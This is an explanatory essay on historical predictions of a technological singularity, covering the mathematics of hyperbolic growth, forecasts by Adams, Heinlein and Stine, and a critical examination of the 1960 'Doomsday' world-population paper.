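# Predictions of a technological singularity around 1960, why they were dropped, and how they came back

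## What is a singularity, and how can growth reach infinity on a date?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technical change becomes so fast, or its results so strange, that human life cannot go on in its familiar form. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a formula stops giving a usable value, as 1/x does when x is zero. Between about 1950 and 1965, a number of engineers, mathematicians and science-fiction writers plotted top speeds, energy use, scientific knowledge and population, and drew curves that seemed to rise without limit by some fixed date. In the best-known example, published in the journal *Science* in 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues predicted that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Most forecasters later gave up such predictions, but economists, artificial intelligence (AI)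 forecasters and accelerationists have since revived them in altered forms. Accelerationists want technological and economic change to go faster, or think that nobody can hold it back.

Some of the curves showed population, some showed economic output, and others showed the state of technology. These don't have to move together. A country's population can stop growing while its output doubles, and its machines may improve quickly or slowly in the meantime. The same mathematics of growth applies to all three.

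### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per year, so the doubling time never changes. At about 7.2 percent a year, 100 units become 200 after ten years, 400 after twenty, and a little over 100,000 after a century. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the slower examples of a bank account that earns 1 percent and doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows by 3 percent and doubles in about 23. A quantity that grows exponentially becomes enormous, but it is still finite on any date.

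In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If the curve again starts at 100 units and has 100 years to run, the growth rate is 1 percent a year at 100 units, 2 percent at 200 and 4 percent at 400. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25, the third 12.5, and so on. Each doubling takes half of the time left, so infinitely many fit into the 100 years. After t years the size is 10,000 / (100 − t). This formula divides by zero at t = 100, and that date is called the curve's finite-time singularity.

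Logistic growth starts out exponential, then slows and levels off at a limit, forming an S-curve. Suppose the 100 units begin by doubling every ten years, but their surroundings can hold only 10,000. The three curves then compare as follows.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic (S-curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 200 | 111 | 198 |
| 50 | 3,200 | 200 | 2,440 |
| 90 | 51,200 | 1,000 | 8,380 |
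| 99 | 95,500 | 10,000 | 9,060 |
| 100 | 102,400 | no value | 9,120 |

The hyperbolic curve stays far below the exponential one for nearly the whole century. It overtakes only about five weeks before the end, and on the last day it passes 3.6 million. The exponential curve and the S-curve differ by 1 percent after the first decade, which is less than the error in most historical data, so someone who sees only the early part of one can easily mistake it for the other.

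The S-curve and the hyperbola can both come from the logistic equation, in which growth is proportional to the present size multiplied by the room left under a ceiling. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, consider what happens if the ceiling moves. People raise the number that the earth can support when they invent farming, fertilisers and vaccines. If they raise it more than in proportion to their own numbers, the room left keeps growing and the equation yields a hyperbola. For population at least, much of the dispute between the two curves is therefore about whether people can keep raising the ceiling faster than they approach it.

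### The general case

The halving in the example is convenient, but a much weaker kind of feedback also produces an infinite value on a date. Let N be the size of the growing quantity, N₀ its size at the start, and c a positive constant. Suppose that

dN/dt = c N^(1+ε),

where dN/dt is the amount added per year and ε (epsilon) is a number above zero. Dividing both sides by N gives the growth rate, c N^ε, which rises as N rises. To solve the equation, bring everything with N in it to one side and integrate. The result is

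N^(−ε) = N₀^(−ε) − cεt.

The left side is one divided by a power of N, so it shrinks as N grows. The right side falls in a straight line, by the same amount every year, and a straight line that falls must reach zero. When it does, N is infinite. That happens at

t = 1 / (c ε N₀^ε).

In the earlier example, ε = 1, c = 0.0001 and N₀ = 100, which gives t = 100 years, as expected. If ε is exactly zero, the equation becomes dN/dt = cN. Its solution is the ordinary exponential N₀e^(ct), where e is Euler's number (about 2.718), and it remains finite at every date.

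Each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. With ε = 1, each takes half as long. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 0.93, so the doublings shorten slowly, but infinitely many of them still fit in a finite time. With ε = 0, all doublings take equally long and the total time has no bound. Johansen and Sornette note that any positive ε, however small, is enough to make the total finite.

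A smaller power ε does postpone the date. Since c N₀^ε is the growth rate at the start, the time left is 1 divided by the product of ε and that rate. A quantity that now grows by 1 percent a year has 100 years left if ε is 1, and 1,000 years left if ε is 0.1. Naming a date therefore requires estimating ε from data that are rough for recent centuries and little better than guesses for ancient ones. Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the singular date for world population, and all three curves captured the acceleration, so the evidence cannot support a date given to the day.

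Not every growth rate that rises with size leads to a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that improve AI, considers a rate that rises only with the logarithm of size. Successive doubling times then shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and their sum grows without limit. Such growth eventually outpaces any exponential, but it never reaches infinity on a date. The study also considers growth that happens in steps rather than continuously. If no step can be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many steps fit before any date, so the quantity stays finite however much each step adds. A singularity therefore requires steps that shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total duration to be finite.

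### Why the infinite value is not an event

Suppose the units in the example are people. The eighth doubling falls in the last year of the century and has to finish in less than five months, but human pregnancy lasts nine. The formula therefore fails well before its singular date, however well it fitted the previous 98 years. The infinite population it gives for that date is not a forecast, and the mathematics shows only that growth must leave the curve earlier.

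The equation does not establish how a population will stop following a hyperbola. The population could crash, level off, or settle into slow exponential growth. Johansen and Sornette call singularities idealisations that foreshadow "an important transition or change of regime", and they expect the change to be abrupt, but that expectation needs separate evidence.

Some economists will not use equations that reach infinity in finite time. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, observes that published models of economic growth usually avoid this by design, on the ground that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. He objects that a simplified model should not be expected to hold for all time. This seems right, since biologists use the exponential formula for bacteria in a dish during the hours in which it works, even though it eventually fails. The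 useful test is whether a hyperbola fits some long stretch of the past better than an equally simple alternative.

Felten doubts that this ever happens, writing that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially. In a comment under the Princeton CITP post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that population had, with its growth rate rising from about 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. The figures in Johansen and Sornette support Christiano. World population took more than 1,600 years to double from 300 million to 600 million, but only 123 years to double from one billion to two billion, which it reached in 1927, and 47 years to double again to four billion. So human population did grow hyperbolically over a long period. Felten was writing about machine intelligence, however, and population figures cannot settle whether that can grow faster than exponentially.

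A prediction of infinity means that a model has failed, except when the measure can become infinite without anything odd happening. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of the average time between a machine's failures, which becomes infinite if the machine becomes perfectly reliable. The percentage of tasks the same machine does correctly would only reach 100. The number of people or tonnes of steel cannot become infinite.

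### Three meanings of one word

The oldest sense of "singularity", and the only exact one, is a formula's value going to infinity. The word has since gained two other senses. One is a point beyond which nobody can foresee human affairs. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave this sense its best-known form in 1983, in a passage that Singularity Weblog reprints. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. The other is runaway self-improvement by machines, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion".

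None of these implies the others. A nuclear war could make the future unforeseeable without any growth. Machines could improve themselves very fast for a few years and then level off on an S-curve, without anything becoming infinite. Sandberg lists nine meanings found in the literature, including literally infinite progress, which he says few people, if any, find plausible.

Some versions conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), pointed out that a forecaster who extends today's smooth trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, contradicts both of the other camps. One camp holds that such machines would be unpredictable, so nobody could extend the trend that far. The other holds that they would speed up research, which would make the trend steeper.

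The word's meaning has since become even looser. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claimed that the singularity had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Three months later Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting to expect rapid change. Introducing the speech in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) remarked that the singularity was in its early stages and cited AI's work at the frontier of science. His claim is about what machines can do and involves no quantity that becomes infinite.

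### What von Neumann said, and what he wrote

The term had appeared in print 25 years before Vinge's article, although Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining it. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing, died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, wrote a long memorial article for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. He writes that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

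Later writers have relied heavily on that one sentence. It contains no date or mechanism, and it does not mention thinking machines, population or a curve. Ulam does not put the words in quotation marks, make clear which of the two men chose them, or say when they talked. The sentence ends a paragraph about von Neumann's character and tastes, right after a worry that humanity might lose interest in abstract science, and the next paragraph is about his sense of humour. In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, Ulam (1957) described his first draft as "written in haste" and uncorrected, though he still had time to change it.

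The word "essential" may be a clue to the meaning. A hyperbola that rises to infinity has what mathematicians call a pole, a simpler kind of singularity than an essential one. Near an *essential* singularity, a function does not settle towards any value, not even infinity. On the next page, Ulam describes von Neumann's habit of forecasting from history as "a sort of analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is known, which a singularity can block. If the phrase was a technical joke between two mathematicians, it fits the failure of foresight much better than it fits infinite growth. But "essential" is also an ordinary adjective, and one sentence is not enough evidence to decide between the two readings.

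Von Neumann (1955) gave his own, more definite views on accelerating technology in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay in the June 1955 issue of *Fortune* magazine. He argued that industry had made everything faster since the eighteenth century, yet most human activities still took about as long as before because people's reactions and habits set the pace. Firms, armies and states had used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time, over more territory. This kept the strains of progress bearable while there was room to expand, but by the middle of the twentieth century that room had run out. Weapons could now reach anywhere, and countries that had once been large enough to defend themselves no longer were. He expected the crisis to grow between 1955 and 1980 beyond anything earlier, and wrote that nobody could say how it would end.

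Von Neumann saw no way to stop progress by banning the dangerous parts. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together, and that even military secrecy can separate them for only perhaps five years. A ban would have to cover the whole world, and an authority able to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled their quarrels. "For progress there is no cure," he concluded. He thought people would instead have to make a long series of small, correct decisions.

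The essay gives a mechanism and a rough period, which Ulam's sentence does not, but the mechanism is nearly the reverse of a blow-up. Trouble comes because accelerating technology runs into the finite size of the earth. The essay describes computers as tools for calculation, planning and factory control. It never mentions computers designing better computers, and it does not use the word "singularity".

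The closest thing to it comes at the end, in a passage that the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note* reprints. Von Neumann wrote that technological changes transform politics and society in ways nobody can work out beforehand, and that most first guesses are wrong. A few pages earlier, he had guessed that energy might be free within a few decades, and that by about the same time people would probably be intervening in the climate on a scale then hard to imagine.

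## Who predicted that technical progress would rise without limit?

Writers had put dates on accelerating progress long before von Neumann took up the subject. Between 1909 and 1961, an American historian, a designer, a novelist and a rocket engineer each drew a rising curve of human powers and extended it into the future. On the engineer's curve, speed became nearly infinite in 1982.

### Early laws of acceleration

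The historian Henry Adams finished his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" on 1 January 1909, and it appeared after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). Adams believed that human thought passes through phases, as ice turns to water and then to steam, and that each phase moves far faster than the one before. He thought a Mechanical Phase had begun around 1600 with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, and had perhaps ended around 1900, when physicists turned to electricity and radium. Under his law of squares, the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the previous one. The Mechanical Phase had lasted 300 years, so the Religious Phase before it should have lasted 90,000. The Electric Phase that followed would last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917. An Ethereal Phase of about four years would then "bring Thought to the limit of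 its possibilities in the year 1921".

Adams also considered a Mechanical Phase that ran until 2000. It would last 400 years, the next phase 20 and the last about four and a half, ending around 2025. He called the effect on the length of the last phase negligible. That phase grows by only a few months, but its end date moves by more than a century.

A worse fault is that the rule's results depend on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years are also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 months is 60 months, or five years. If Adams had counted in months, the Electric Phase would have ended in 1905. Repeated square roots also shrink towards one, not zero. After the four-year phase would come phases of two years, 1.4 years, 1.2 years and so on, each lasting more than a year, so an endless series would take for ever. Adams reached a final date only because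 he stopped the series after the four-year phase.

His figures didn't imply a final date either. He estimated that the power at society's disposal had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900, doubling ten times. Frederick Lewis Allen's *The Big Change* (1952) quotes an earlier estimate by Adams that the useful power from the world's coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Steady doubling is exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. Adams seems to have known how loosely he was reasoning. He had written in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904) that "images are not arguments", and he later left it to physicists to find a better formula.

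Buckminster Fuller, the American designer who popularized the geodesic dome, measured knowledge instead of power. In 1946 he published a chart of the dates at which chemists had discovered the elements, and took their quickening pace as a sign that people were acquiring knowledge at an accelerating rate. But the full title of a later version, *Profile of the Industrial Revolution as Exposed by the Chronological Rate*, ends with the words "the 92 Elements", and a count of those elements cannot rise past 92. Chemists have since made heavier elements, and Fuller observed in *Superatomics* that these come in numerical order, each requiring a greater concentration of energy than the last.

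Fuller had more faith in a curve of living standards. In a talk reproduced in the Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Accelerating Acceleration*, he recalls working out what share of humanity lived comfortably. He counted a family as comfortable if it had machines that did the work of 100 slaves. The share was below 1 percent in 1900, later 4 percent, and 28 percent in 1951. He ran a curve through those three points, and it reached 100 percent in 2000. This prediction is about the economy, and it has a limit, since the share cannot exceed 100 percent.

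By the middle of the century, the British historian Arnold Toynbee also thought that history was accelerating at an increasing rate. He considered this an observation rather than an article of faith.

### Heinlein's four curves

Science-fiction writers had a professional interest in such curves because they needed to know roughly when an invention might arrive. "Where Were We?", L. Sprague de Camp's 1952 article in the magazine *Galaxy*, reviewed Victorian stories about the later twentieth century and judged that their authors had predicted little better than chance. De Camp wrote that readers thought more highly of them because people remember successful forecasts and forget wild guesses. "Where To?", an essay by Robert Heinlein, then one of the best-known science-fiction writers in America, began on the next page. An editor's note presented it as the work of "modern methods of extrapolation".

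Heinlein drew a single "curve of human achievement" to represent the use of power, the speed of transport, the number of scientists, the growth of knowledge and other things. He extended it into the future in four ways. Line 1 goes flat at once. Line 2 rises for a while, but more and more slowly, like the top of an S-curve. Line 3 continues at the present slope, and line 4 keeps getting steeper. Heinlein wrote that common sense favours the first two and that very daring minds choose the third. He chose the fourth because he saw "no reason, mathematical, scientific, or historical" for the curve to flatten. He concluded that people could count on at least eight times as much change in the next fifty years as in the last fifty.

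This is a weak argument. An S-curve starts out exponential, so past growth could fit either line 2 or line 4, and the fact that Heinlein knew of no limit is poor evidence that none existed. He described a possible one later in the essay. Scientific knowledge had piled up in such disorder, he wrote, that finding two known facts and combining them into a third might take a lifetime. He called this "the Crisis of the Librarian" and thought it the greatest crisis of the age. If he was right, research would slow as knowledge grew, unless somebody found a better way to organise it.

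Line 4 shows exponential growth, which doesn't lead to a singularity. Change that grows eightfold every fifty years keeps doubling about every seventeen years. Nobody could check the eightfold claim either, because the graph has no numbers and no common unit for adding horsepower to mathematics.

A post on the blog Observational Epidemiology, *We'll largely skip over the author's fixation on casual nudity* (2018), objects that the graph starts in 1900, at the end of an earlier burst of invention. Starting it a few decades earlier would have spoiled its shape. The post also doubts that progress sped up steadily from the 1900s to the 1930s, and suggests that Heinlein was writing when several steep S-curves happened to coincide. That would explain why an exponential future seemed natural in 1952, though the post contains no measurements of its own.

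Heinlein followed the graph with nineteen predictions. New building technology would make every existing house obsolete within fifteen years. A constitutional amendment would abolish the borders between American states in about 1990. By 2000 people would have explored the solar system and begun to build a ship for the nearest star. He also foresaw a telephone small enough for a handbag. Black Gate's *Robert A. Heinlein Predicts the Future… of 2000!* credits him with the telephone but finds most of the expected achievements very inaccurate. He did much better with a second list, of things that people would not get soon, if ever, such as time travel, faster-than-light travel and manlike robots. In that list he ignored his own axiom that the more extravagant a prediction sounds, the more likely it is to come true.

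### Stine's speed curve

G. Harry Stine thought even line 4 was too cautious. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, he was a rocket engineer at the White Sands testing range. He lost that job after he publicly called the American space programme "fat, dumb, and happy". By 1961 he was looking for promising inventions for a New York research company. He published "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" in May of that year, and the anthologist Judith Merril reprinted much of it as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*.

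Stine explained his method with a trend curve, which plots the best performance reached so far, and he chose speed as the simplest case. A person in 30,000 BC could walk at 4 mph and run at about 10. A rider in 2000 BC could reach 30. Ships rose from almost zero to 40 mph by 1800, and trains from 10 mph in 1830 to 128 in 1905. Aeroplanes started at 30 mph in 1903, reached 200 in the 1920s and 500 in the late 1930s, and passed the speed of sound in 1947. He put Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, in 1952, although the first such flight took place in November 1953. Rockets came next. His figures give the following doubling times for speed from each record-holder to the next.

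| Date | Fastest vehicle | Speed (mph) | Average doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 BC | None (running) | 10 | – |
| 2000 BC | Horse | 30 | 18,000 years |
| 1800 | Ship | 40 | 9,000 years |
| 1905 | Train | 128 | 63 years |
| Late 1930s | Aeroplane | 500 | 17 years |
| 1952 | Aeroplane at Mach 2 | about 1,300 | 10 years |
| 1957 | Satellite | about 17,500 | 16 months |

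On ordinary graph paper, these points lie almost flat for thousands of years and then shoot up, as an exponential curve also would. Stine therefore replotted them on semi-logarithmic paper, where each equal step up the page multiplies the speed by the same amount. An exponential curve becomes a straight line on this paper because its doubling time is constant. Stine's points still bent upwards because the doublings take less and less time, as the last column of the table shows, so the growth is hyperbolic.

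He then tried a third kind of paper, with a reversed logarithmic scale for time as well, and reported that the curve turned upwards even there. Such a scale counts the years back from a chosen date. A hyperbola appears as a straight line on it only if that date is the singular one, and bends upwards if the date is too late. The extra bend may therefore have come from the choice of date and not from the speeds.

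Some of the steepness at the end also comes from comparing crewed vehicles with an uncrewed one. The record-holders up to 1952 carried people, but Sputnik did not. Germany's V-2 rocket, also uncrewed, had already flown at about 3,500 mph in 1944. From the V-2 to Sputnik, speed doubled every five or six years, not every 16 months. The general pattern still holds, since five or six years is less than ten.

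### The forecast that worked

According to Stine, members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew this curve in 1953 to persuade people that space flight was coming and that the Air Force should act. They extended it and concluded that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and, shortly afterwards, escape velocity, the speed needed to leave the earth altogether. Sputnik reached orbit on 4 October 1957, and a Soviet probe reached escape velocity in January 1959.

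If the story is accurate, the forecast was remarkable. An exponential curve, with speed doubling every ten years from Mach 2, would have put the first vehicle in orbit around 1990, far too late. But the evidence is Stine's account from eight years later. He worked closely with Colonel William O. Davis, a former chief of the office, so he was well placed to know what its members had drawn, but he was also arguing for the method.

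The experts of the day had underestimated how quickly space flight would develop. Merril recalls in the introduction that I. M. Levitt, the director of the Fels Planetarium, predicted shortly after Sputnik that a rocket would carry a person into space by 1968 and that people would travel to the Moon in about 2000. Stine himself had guessed 1967 for a man in orbit. Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth in April 1961, and astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. For about a decade, anyone who expected space flight to speed up made better predictions than most of the specialists.

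But the Air Force had more than a curve to go on. By 1953 its officers had seen the V-2, and engineers in both superpowers were working on larger rockets. They knew what sort of machine would reach orbit and roughly how much energy it would need, so they only had to estimate from the curve when somebody would build it.

### Why there should always be a next vehicle

Stine extended the same curve beyond rockets and predicted that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", or perhaps sooner. He justified this by arguing that the speed of each kind of vehicle follows an S-curve, rising sharply after the vehicle is invented and levelling off at a practical limit. A vehicle based on a new idea then takes over and starts a steeper rise. Horses gave way to trains, trains to aeroplanes and aeroplanes to rockets, and the combined curve kept getting steeper even though each vehicle's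 own curve flattened. Ray Kurzweil later made this pattern into a general law of technology.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who says that speed must level off because aeroplane speeds have. A critic in 1905 who worked out the top speed of steam trains would have learned nothing about jets. The argument is also better than Heinlein's, because it allows for limits and explains how progress has got past them.

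It doesn't show that inventors will always find another vehicle, as they did after the horse, the train and the aeroplane. For the trend to reach infinity on a particular date, new vehicles would also have to arrive at ever shorter intervals, or bring ever larger gains, without end. A trend curve always makes this look easier than it is, because it includes only the best performance so far. It can therefore never fall, and it leaves out every hoped-for replacement that never came.

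Stine wrote that the trouble with a trend curve is that "it doesn't tell you how it is going to happen", and he admitted that he had no idea how anybody could travel at near-infinite speed. But because the curve went to infinity by 1982, he concluded that a major breakthrough had to be on its way, probably within a few years, and that it might be an anti-gravity machine. The curve showed only what inventors had already achieved, so it could not be evidence that they were about to achieve something unknown to physics. Einstein's theory of relativity had ruled out any vehicle faster than light more than half a century earlier. People's top speed has barely risen since the first flight around the Moon in 1968.

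The predicted date was as poorly supported as the mechanism. A simple hyperbola (ε = 1 in the equation given earlier) that passes through Stine's speeds for 1800 and 1905 goes to infinity in about 1953. Someone who used this method in 1905 would therefore have predicted infinite speed by about 1953, but pilots only reached Mach 2 for the first time that year.

### Everything else by 2000

Stine claimed that all trend curves, not just the one for speed, were rising in the same way and would go to infinity before 2000. He predicted that by 1981 a single person would control as much energy as the sun produces. A large car engine of 1961 delivered perhaps 150 horsepower. Reaching the sun's output from there takes about 71 doublings, or one every three and a half months for twenty years. Stine did notice that anyone using so much energy would need somewhere to get rid of it. One person using it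 on earth would release about two billion times as much energy as the planet receives in sunlight.

He concluded from the curve of life expectancy that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. That would require life expectancy to rise by at least a year every year. Much of its earlier rise had come from saving children, who could then reach the same old age as other people. That source of growth runs out once nearly all children survive.

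Stine's prediction about computers was more modest. He estimated that the human brain had about four billion neural circuits and thought that engineers might build a computer with as many by 1970, either as one large machine or as several smaller ones linked together. He asked whether such machines would think, but did not answer. His prediction was wrong mainly about the date, since single chips passed four billion transistors in the 2010s. His figure for the brain was also far too low, at least if a circuit means a nerve cell, since the brain has around 86 billion of them.

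Stine complained that writers usually extended one curve and held everything else constant, and he wanted forecasters to consider all the curves together. This is sensible advice, because one invention often makes another possible, but he also used it to dismiss limits. He wrote that world population would outgrow the earth early in the twenty-first century, and that starvation, birth control or mass destruction would not prevent this because, judging by the other curves, such things were "apparently not in the cards". He was thus defending each extrapolation with other extrapolations, none of which had independent support. Platt (1965) soon replied to such forecasts that exponential growth cannot continue indefinitely in any field.

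### Stine's readers in the 1990s

Stine returned to the subject in *State of the Art* (1985), subtitled "Science Fiction is Still Too Conservative!". By then, 1981 and 1982 had passed without the personal sun or infinitely fast ship he had predicted for those years. This time he left out the most extreme curves and predicted that in a hundred years people everywhere would be numerous, rich and largely in control of nature.

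The 1961 article found new readers on an internet mailing list about the technological future. Gregory Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, recommended it both as an early statement of the singularity and as a warning against naive extrapolation. He found the speed graph dramatic but the prediction from it deeply flawed. He noted that population had levelled off in many countries and that nobody had built a machine with human intelligence in 1970 or since. He thought the forecast of living for ever might still come largely true if nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, arrived quickly. He wrote that Stine might be more right than wrong in overall outline, and praised the article for printing a drawing of a Moon colony without giving a year for it.

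The Australian writer Damien Broderick, who was then finishing *The Spike*, a book about the singularity, had recently asked Stine about the old predictions. Broderick (1996), in *Re: PREDICTION*, reports that Stine didn't back off and answered that science fiction was *still* too conservative.

Broderick was much harsher about the method than Sullivan had been. In the extract from the book in Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, he calls the trend curves "totally bogus" because they join four or five separate histories that have little to do with one another. Runners break records year after year, but nobody expects one to run a mile in a tenth of a second. The speed forecast also depended on the energy forecast, because pushing a 100-ton ship to 99.99 percent of the speed of light takes more energy than a hundred million one-megaton bombs release.

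Broderick still expected a singularity around the middle of the twenty-first century, and thought that something like Stine's future might arrive after another 50 or 100 years. He may be right, but anyone who rejects the speed and energy curves as a guide to 1982 needs other evidence for 2050.

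## What did the 1960 "Doomsday" paper calculate, and was it serious?

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" appeared in *Science* on 4 November 1960, six months before Stine's article. Unlike Stine, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, all of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, wrote down an equation, fitted it to historical estimates and gave margins of error. Their curve followed a single quantity, world population, so Broderick's complaint that Stine's speed curve joined several separate histories does not apply to it. They also filled the paper with jokes, and readers have disagreed ever since about how much of it they meant seriously.

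Von Foerster was a physicist from Vienna and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and societies regulate themselves. He was not a demographer, but he knew the mathematics of populations. Biologists still use the von Foerster equation, which he published in 1959 in work on dividing cells.

### Why people might not follow an S-curve

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) begins with an imaginary population that has unlimited food and no enemies. Its members reproduce and die at constant rates. The paper defines the population's productivity, a, as the birth rate minus the death rate. Since a is constant, the population grows exponentially.

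"Productivity" here means the rate at which a population grows, not output per worker or per hour, as economists use the word. A poor country with many births and few deaths is highly productive in this sense.

Real populations run short of food and space. Biologists usually allow for this by assuming that the growth rate per member, *a*, falls in a straight line as the number of members, *N*, rises, which produces the S-curve. "Doomsday" accepts that this works for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. These organisms cannot communicate well enough to cooperate, so each extra one is mainly another competitor.

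They thought people were different, and explained why in the language of game theory, the mathematical study of conflict and cooperation. Fruit flies play a game with many players, in which one player's gain is roughly another's loss. People can talk, so they can form coalitions. If the coalitions grow until they include everyone, humanity becomes a single player with nature as its only opponent. A larger coalition has more skills to draw on, so extra people make the environment less dangerous and improve living conditions. The authors pointed to the long build-up of societies, the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication. They therefore let productivity rise with numbers:

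a = a₀N^(1/k),

where a₀ and k are constants to be estimated from data.

The argument about coalitions supports the claim that a rises with N, but doesn't establish how fast. It is also consistent with productivity rising with the logarithm of N, in which case the population would never reach infinity on any date. The infinity comes from the formula the authors chose, which they called tentative.

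The argument also depends on humanity acting as one player, but in 1960 two alliances were aiming nuclear missiles at each other. Time magazine reported on the paper that month and listed a cooperative world society and the avoidance of nuclear war among the forecast's conditions.

### From a growth rate to a date

Multiplying productivity by population gives the number of people added per year:

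dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k).

This is the blow-up equation given earlier, with ε = 1/k. Solving it in the same way, and writing t₀ for the singular date, gives the paper's main formula,

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k,

where K stands for (k/a₀)^k. The authors named t₀ "doomsday", since on that date N becomes infinite and "the clever population annihilates itself". They also called it a singularity, in the exact mathematical sense of the word.

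They then collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. Their sources included encyclopedias, almanacs and publications of the League of Nations and the United Nations. They dropped estimates that seemed to be copied from one another, and used the method of least squares, which picks the constants that make the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. The results were:

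- t₀ = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years
- K = 179 billion, plus or minus 14 billion
- k = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009

The root mean square deviation, a kind of average gap between the estimates and the curve, was about 7 percent. The authors had called productivity a "weak function" of population, but the dependence is not weak, because with k so close to 1, doubling the population roughly doubles its growth rate.

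For the year 1700, the time left is about 327 years. Raised to the power 0.99, that becomes 308, and 179 billion divided by 308 is about 580 million people. The population doubles when the time left has shrunk to 2^(−1/k) of its starting value, so each doubling takes a fraction 1 − 2^(−1/k) of the time left. That fraction is 0.503 when k is 0.99, so the doubling from 1700 takes about 165 years. The printed equation appears to have 0.445 instead of 0.503, which must be a slip because it would require k to be about 1.18.

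| Date | Years left | Population from the formula | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of Christ (t = 0) | 2,027 | 95 million | 0.05% | 1,020 years |
| 1700 | 327 | 580 million | 0.3% | 165 years |
| 1900 | 127 | 1.5 billion | 0.8% | 64 years |
| 1960 | 67 | 2.8 billion | 1.5% | 34 years |
| 2000 | 27 | 6.9 billion | 3.7% | 14 years |
| 2016 | 11 | 17 billion | 9% | 5.5 years |
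| January 2026 | 0.87 | 205 billion | 114% | 5 months |

### How good was the fit?

The formula fits recent centuries well. The population in 1960 was about 3 billion, and the formula's figure was about 7 percent too low. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) fitted a similar curve to newer data and got a singular date of 2030, well inside the 1960 result's margin of error. The newer estimates give 580 million people for about 1700, the same as the old formula.

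The 1960 formula fits earlier times much less well. Yakovenko found that the steep hyperbola applies only from about 1700, and fitted the previous eleven thousand years with a much slower curve. At the time of Christ, the slower curve gives about 190 million people, twice as many as the 1960 formula. One gap of that size among 24 points would push the root mean square deviation above 7 percent. The ancient estimates that von Foerster and colleagues used must therefore have been far lower than today's, and their claim to have matched two thousand years of growth depends on those low estimates.

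The stated margins of error measure only how far the estimates scatter around the curve, not whether the estimates are right. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports that later researchers with more data obtained values of k between 0.7 and 1, a far wider range than the stated plus or minus 0.009.

The authors were still confident enough to write that Charlemagne, given the formula and the evidence of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They described the calculations as simple but did not print them. Charlemagne had no estimates of world population, and the authors took theirs from books published in the twentieth century. The exercise fails with today's estimates. Yakovenko's slower curve, which fits the data up to 1700, puts the singularity in the year 3130, so a forecaster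 using it in 1700 would have been wrong by about 1,100 years.

They also argued that the forecast was safe because it extended only 4 percent beyond the last observation. They got that figure by dividing the 69 years from 1958 to 2027 by the 1,958 years since the time of Christ. On the Jewish calendar, which had reached about 5720, the same extrapolation would be little more than 1 percent, but the forecast would be no safer. The forecast also required the population to go from under 3 billion to infinity in those 69 years.

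### Technology that always keeps up

In 1960, worries about population were mostly about food. Von Foerster and colleagues divided opinion between optimists, who trusted farming and industry to keep pace with any number of people, and pessimists, who followed the economist Thomas Malthus in expecting hunger. They sided with the optimists because people had always found the technology to feed themselves. They concluded that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve to death but would "be squeezed to death."

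They based this on a principle they called "adequate technology". The human population had stayed close to the curve through two thousand years and several technological revolutions. They concluded that technology had been adequate for over 100 generations and would remain so for at least three more.

The paper assumes that technology keeps pace with population growth, but it contains no figures for harvests, energy, inventions or economic output. The authors infer from the population curve that technology was adequate, then rely on adequate technology to extend the same curve. They leave open which caused which, writing that people may instead have "produced the appropriate population" for their technological tasks. The calculation predicts an infinite number of people, but it doesn't imply that technical progress or the economy would also become infinite.

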